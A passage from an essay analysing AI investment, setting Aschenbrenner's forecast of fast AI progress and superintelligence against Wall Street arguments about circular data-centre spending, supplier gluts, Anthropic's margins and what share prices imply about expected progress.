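The delay to superintelligence would depend on how many models count as much stronger. Three such waits would take up 180 to 270 days of a year. If research stopped completely during them, the three years of progress that Aschenbrenner forecasts for 2027 would shrink to between 0.8 and 1.5 years. In practice labs would keep working with the previous model, so the loss would be smaller. But even a delay of a few months could move superintelligence from late 2028, as he forecasts, into 2029.

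The waits could also weaken Anthropic's pricing power. Open models are about four months behind the best closed ones, and a wait of two or three months would let them close much of that gap, unless they had to wait too.

Investors without debt could probably bear such a slowdown, but it could ruin option holders. Its effect on the companies would depend on whether their customers kept paying for computing in the meantime.

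### Wall Street's case

Ross Gerber's mockery of the letter is a blunt example of the divide The Economist sees between Wall Street and Silicon Valley. Wall Street's best argument, though, doesn't require any doubt about AI.

In *Hope Amidst the AI Carnage*, David Cahn (2026), who invests in young technology companies, says he thinks AI is now improving very quickly, including at chip design. But he thinks AI shares fell because investors realised that spending on data centres had become unsustainable. He also describes this spending as circular, meaning that AI companies are often each other's customers and investors. If a chip maker invests in a lab and the lab spends the money on chips, the chip maker's sales are real, but they last only as long as somebody keeps supplying the money. 虎嗅网 cites an estimate from the bank UBS that such dealings between Nvidia and OpenAI account for about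 13% of Nvidia's 2026 revenue.

Suppliers can suffer even while spending rises. If spending on data centres goes from $500 billion to $800 billion and then to $900 billion, a manufacturer that expected another rise of $300 billion has built too many factories, and its prices fall even though its customers are spending a record amount. Terry told 周艾琳 that, according to the head of debt investment at a large Wall Street firm, growth in spending could slow like this in 2027 or 2028 because of limits on building data centres. Aschenbrenner expects his holdings to pay off in those same years.

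The internet is the usual precedent. Cisco made much of the equipment that ran it, and people who bought Cisco shares in March 2000 were right about the technology. But the shares then lost nearly 90% of their value and did not pass their old peak until December 2025, so an investor who held on earned only dividends for 25 years.

Anthropic's accounts also give the sceptics some support, because they show that fast growth does not guarantee profits, even for the leading lab. 周艾琳 reports that the company went from an operating profit to an operating loss in the third quarter of 2026, because demand grew so fast that it had to buy extra computing at high short-term prices. Its adjusted margin of 11% for that quarter leaves out some costs.

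Terry answers that AI chips are nothing like the fibre-optic cables of 2000. Only about a tenth of that fibre carried data, whereas customers now rent every AI chip as soon as it is available, and rents have risen more than 60% since May. This is a good argument against the claim that there are already too many chips, but a weaker one against the claim that there will be too many in 2028, because high rents encourage companies to build more.

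Wall Street's case seems strong for memory and neocloud shares, where a glut could arrive before superintelligence, but it is weaker as a reason to expect AI itself to disappoint. Many sceptics also have a practical advantage over Aschenbrenner because they don't need to know the date.

### What share prices imply about AI progress

Aschenbrenner's claim that share prices allow for only 0.3 to 0.6 of a normal year's progress depends on how closely revenue follows progress. His range fits investors' forecasts of $120 billion to $200 billion for Anthropic if revenue quadruples with each ordinary year of progress. If it grows by a factor *k* instead, the progress behind a forecast of *R* billion dollars is:

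*y* = ln(*R* / 81) / ln(*k*)

Here 81 is Anthropic's run-rate in October 2026, in billions of dollars. The answer changes a lot with *k*.

| Growth in revenue per ordinary year of progress | Progress implied by $120 billion | Progress implied by $200 billion |
|---|---|---|
| Fourfold | 0.28 years | 0.65 years |
| Threefold | 0.36 years | 0.82 years |
| Twofold | 0.57 years | 1.30 years |

The 14 months between October 2026 and the end of 2027 would bring about 1.2 years of progress at the old pace. Taken literally, his figure means investors expect AI progress to slow to between a quarter and just over half of its old pace. Few of them can believe that, and they more likely expect revenue to grow more slowly for other reasons, such as competition, cautious customers or Anthropic's size.

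The calculation also uses revenue forecasts rather than share prices. To infer a revenue forecast from a share price, an investor has to assume how much of the revenue becomes profit and how long the profit will last. Anthropic was worth $1.28 trillion on its first day of trading. If investors were paying 20 times the yearly profit they expected at the end of 2027, they expected a profit of $64 billion. That could mean revenue of $160 billion with a profit margin of 40%, or revenue of $640 billion with a margin of 10%.

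The second revenue figure is within Aschenbrenner's base case, and by his rule reaching it would take an extra year of progress. An investor who agreed with him about technology but thought competition would keep margins low could therefore pay the same price as one who expected slow progress.

His argument about Nvidia creates a similar problem. He expects superintelligence to end most companies' profits within years. If investors applied this to Anthropic too, they would pay for fewer years of profit, so faster progress could leave Anthropic's share price unchanged or lower it.

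A price can also be an average of very different outcomes. A 20% chance that Anthropic becomes worth $4.8 trillion and an 80% chance that it is worth $400 billion average out to $1.28 trillion, before any discount for risk or time. Investors who believed those odds would be taking rapid progress seriously, but most of them would look far too cautious if it happened.

Other share prices give Aschenbrenner more support. Memory companies trade at one or two years' profit, which makes sense only if investors expect those profits to collapse. 周艾琳 reports that software and outsourcing shares have climbed back to near their highs for the year, which suggests that investors now expect much less disruption from AI. Slowing AI progress would explain both prices. Baker's view would also explain the software prices, since hard competition between labs would give software companies cheap AI to sell to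 their customers, but it would not explain why memory shares are so cheap while chips are scarce.

Some of the fall may be unrelated to investors' views of AI. Albert Bridge Capital's *AI Peaks and Valleys, Short-Termism, and Stock Price Discovery* (2026) argues that funds with borrowed money and very short horizons now set many share prices. Managers at these funds lose capital quickly after poor returns, so they sell what has just fallen, and other funds then have to sell too. Index funds hold many of the remaining shares and rarely trade them, so each sale moves the price further.

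This would help explain why shares could fall so far while chip rents rose. It also supports Aschenbrenner's claim that some of his holdings are too cheap, but it gives him no reason to expect their prices to recover by the end of 2027.
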